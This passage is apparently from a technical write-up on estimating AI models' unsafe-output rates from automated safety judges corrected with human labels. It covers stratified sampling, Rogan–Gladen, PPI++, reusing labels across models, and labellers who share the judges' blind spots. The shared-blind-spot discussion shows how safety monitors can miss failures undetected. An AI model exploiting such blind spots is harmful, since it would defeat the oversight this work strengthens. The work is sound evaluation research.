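The evaluator can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the labels for a random sample of the outputs that every judge clears. The failure rate is then the average of the rates in the flagged and cleared groups, weighted by each group's share of the pool. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. The table compares three ways of dividing 300 labels.

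| Labels for the 9,000 cleared outputs | Effect of finding one hidden failure | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (0.5% chance each) | +2.0 points | 90% | 0.69 points |
| 150 (half the budget) | +0.6 points | 71% | 0.51 points |
| 270 (as in a simple random sample) | +0.33 points | 54% | 0.93 points |

Spending half the labelling budget on cleared outputs is close to optimal here. Human labels vary much more among the flagged outputs, but the cleared outputs make up nine-tenths of the pool, so the two groups contribute about equally to the uncertainty. With fewer hidden failures, the best share for the cleared group would be smaller. The evaluator has to fix the share in advance, because most samples will contain no hidden failure and the evaluator would then see no reason to keep labelling cleared outputs.

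A sample of cleared outputs with no failures still gives an upper limit on hidden failures. The exact calculation behind the rule of three puts that limit at 5.8% of the whole pool for 45 clean labels, 1.8% for 150, and 1.0% for 270. An evaluator who needs to rule out a large number of hidden failures may therefore prefer to use more than half the labeling budget on cleared outputs, even if this raises the standard error somewhat.

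### Reusing labels from another model

Each test of a model needs its own human labels, even though developers test new versions often and may want to use the labels from one version to correct the judges' verdicts on the next.

Suppose the evaluator has plenty of labels from an old model with a failure rate of 5%, on which judge A has its usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97%. The table shows the estimates the evaluator would get by using those labels for three possible new models. One column uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the raw-rate formula for the failure rate, using the old sensitivity and specificity. The other uses the corrected estimate with the old sample and the old weight of 0.573.

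| New model | True failure rate | Judge A's raw rate | Rogan–Gladen | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails more often; judge unchanged | 10% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Fails as often; judge's specificity falls to 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Fails more often; judge's sensitivity falls to 40% | 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The corrected estimate is wrong in all three cases, because it assumes that the labelled sample and the pool come from the same model. Rogan–Gladen handles the first case correctly, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and allows the failure rate to change. In the last case, the new model is twice as unsafe as the old one, but both methods make it look slightly safer.

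A judge's error rates can differ substantially between models. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Each figure is based on about 137 answers on average, so chance could explain part of the difference. The test method also mattered. Among Llama's answers, another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the method. Changing the score at which JailJudge flags an answer would not solve this, because its scores barely separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

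On Gao's data, the same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Much of the gap must come from the filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which removed the easy answers. But the comparison is still a reason not to assume that a judge's published accuracy will hold on a new test.

Reused labels can do even more harm when the evaluator compares two models. Fiedler studied this with exam questions, where the judges marked answers right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With shared labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind using one judge and 22 using another, and both 95% intervals for the difference lay entirely below zero.

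The cause was a large difference in how well the judges assessed the two models. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge is no better than guessing, and judge A's J is 0.77. One judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

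PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave the right direction, but its estimates of 14 to 15 points were too large. With separate labels, Rogan–Gladen was no longer overconfident, but its intervals were around 100 points wide.

Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before sharing labels. A large difference is a clear warning, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero.

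### When carrying over error rates pays

If both methods use the same human labels on a random sample of the tested model's outputs, there is little reason to choose Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples even PPI with a fixed weight of 1 is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Rogan–Gladen has the advantage only when the evaluator knows the judge's error rates from much more data than the new labels provide.

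If judge A's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, its 10,000 verdicts would give a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the best corrected estimate with 300 labels. But the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity falls from 97% to 96% on the new model, the estimate rises from 5% to 6.2%. This 1.2-point error is larger than the standard error of the corrected estimate. A one-point fall in sensitivity lowers the estimate by only 0.06 points, because there are 19 times as many safe outputs as unsafe ones.

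*Noisy but Valid* uses error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. With judge A, 300 labels and a limit of 10%, the test works like this:

1. Convert the limit into a flag rate. If 10% of outputs were unsafe, judge A would flag 3% + 0.77 × 10% = 10.7%.
2. Subtract a margin for chance variation in the pool and in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. With 15 unsafe and 285 safe outputs in the labelled sample, the margin is about 2.3 points.
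3. Certify the model if the judge flags less than the remaining 8.4% of the pool.

Judge A flags 6.85%, so the model passes. The margin keeps the chance of certifying a model at or above the limit to about 5%. That guarantee relies on bell-curve approximations, which are less accurate when the sample contains few failures.

The paper gives a condition for when this test is more likely to certify a safe model than a test based on human labels alone. Judge A does not meet it here, but a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would. In the paper's experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better, especially with poor judges. A version given the judge's true error rates did better than all of them, which again shows that the benefit comes from good outside knowledge of the judge. The paper's method estimates the error rates from the tested model's labels, so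 using older error rates would add the assumption that they have not changed.

Shen and colleagues use a less rigid approach called constrained maximum likelihood. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the labels and verdicts, while keeping the sensitivity and specificity within set ranges. Without those ranges, the method is about as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

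An evaluator can set the ranges from outside knowledge, for example by assuming that specificity lies between 95% and 98%. In the experiments, Shen and colleagues derived the ranges from the same human labels they used for the estimate. They used 75% intervals, which should miss the true value about a quarter of the time, so the method allows some bias but reduces scatter.

In tests on toxic comments and chatbot safety, this method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that allowed error rates to differ with the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% in some tests with few labels. The gains shrink as the number of labels grows. If the ranges are fixed in advance and wrong, more labels do not remove the bias, so the method eventually does worse than PPI++. When failures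 are rare, most of this bias comes from a wrong range for specificity.

All these methods need some evidence that the judge behaves the same way on the new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) describes a way to test this. The method learns to convert a judge's scores into expected labels on one model, then labels a small sample from each new model and checks whether the average prediction error is zero. In a test with 4,961 chat prompts, the conversion worked for three variants of the original system. It failed for a fourth, deliberately unhelpful variant, whose labels averaged 0.31 lower than the scores predicted. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the test showed agreement with that model rather than with people.

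A small sample can detect a change that large, but it would usually miss smaller changes that matter when failures are rare. With 100 labels and judge A, the check would usually miss an average error of less than about 3 percentage points, which is large compared with a failure rate of 5%. An evaluator with a random labelled sample from the new model can also use it to calculate a corrected estimate that does not depend on the old labels. The check is most useful when there are too few new labels for that estimate, but then it can rule out only large changes.

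### When the labels are wrong

Even a random sample from the right model cannot help if the labellers miss the same failures as the judges. Let b be the rate of failures in the judges' blind spot, as a share of all outputs, and m the share of those that the labellers also miss. If the labellers make no other mistakes, then

long-run average of the corrected estimate = failure rate − m × b

The judges' verdicts don't appear in this formula because the adjustment still averages zero. In the earlier example of a safer model, the failure rate was 0.3% and the judges missed two-thirds of the failures, so b was 0.2%. If labellers miss half of the failures that the judges missed, the estimate converges to 0.2% instead of 0.3%, and adding more labels narrows the interval around that wrong value.

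Labellers' false alarms raise the estimate, and when failures are rare they can outweigh the misses. Labellers who wrongly mark one safe output in 200 as unsafe add 0.5 percentage points, more than the safer model's entire failure rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the research team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. That is good for difficult answers, but in a pool where 5% of outputs are failures, a 5% error rate would produce as many labelling errors as failures.

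Labellers may also apply a different standard from the one the evaluator intends. Schwinn and colleagues asked whether the model was trying to comply, so an answer with useless instructions could still count as harmful. An evaluator measuring how often a model gives dangerous help would need a different rule, and would get a lower failure rate from the same answers. *Noisy but Valid* notes that people may disagree about the correct label in safety judgements. Its guarantee then applies to the labellers' standard, including any bias they have.

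The risk is greatest when another language model supplies the labels. Suppose the evaluator of the safer model replaces the human labellers with a model that has the same blind spot as the judges. Its labels match the judges' verdicts on every output, so the judges appear perfect and nothing in the data would reveal the problem. The corrected estimate is 0.1% every time, with an interval from 0.04% to 0.16%, although the true rate is 0.3%.

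In Cowen-Breen and colleagues' test of MultiPPI on biographies, the reference labels may share the judges' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the biographies and supplied the reference labels, and the judges were copies of another Gemini model. Taking the majority of five verdicts from one model removes occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues defend the labels by citing a 2023 study in which this method agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. That study is older than both Gemini models, so it did not check these labels. Even with 95% agreement, the estimated rate could be off by up to 5 percentage points if all the disagreements went the same way. The task makes large errors less likely, because the model compared each text with a stated fact instead of relying on memory.

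The test is still good evidence of how closely MultiPPI can reproduce a set of reference labels on a limited budget, but it cannot show how close those labels are to the truth.

An evaluator can estimate m by hiding known failures among the outputs sent to labellers. If the labellers catch 40 of 50, they miss about 20% of failures of that kind. This works only for kinds of failure that are already recognised. To look for others, the evaluator could give specialists source documents and enough time to verify each answer in a random sample of outputs that both the judges and the labellers have cleared.
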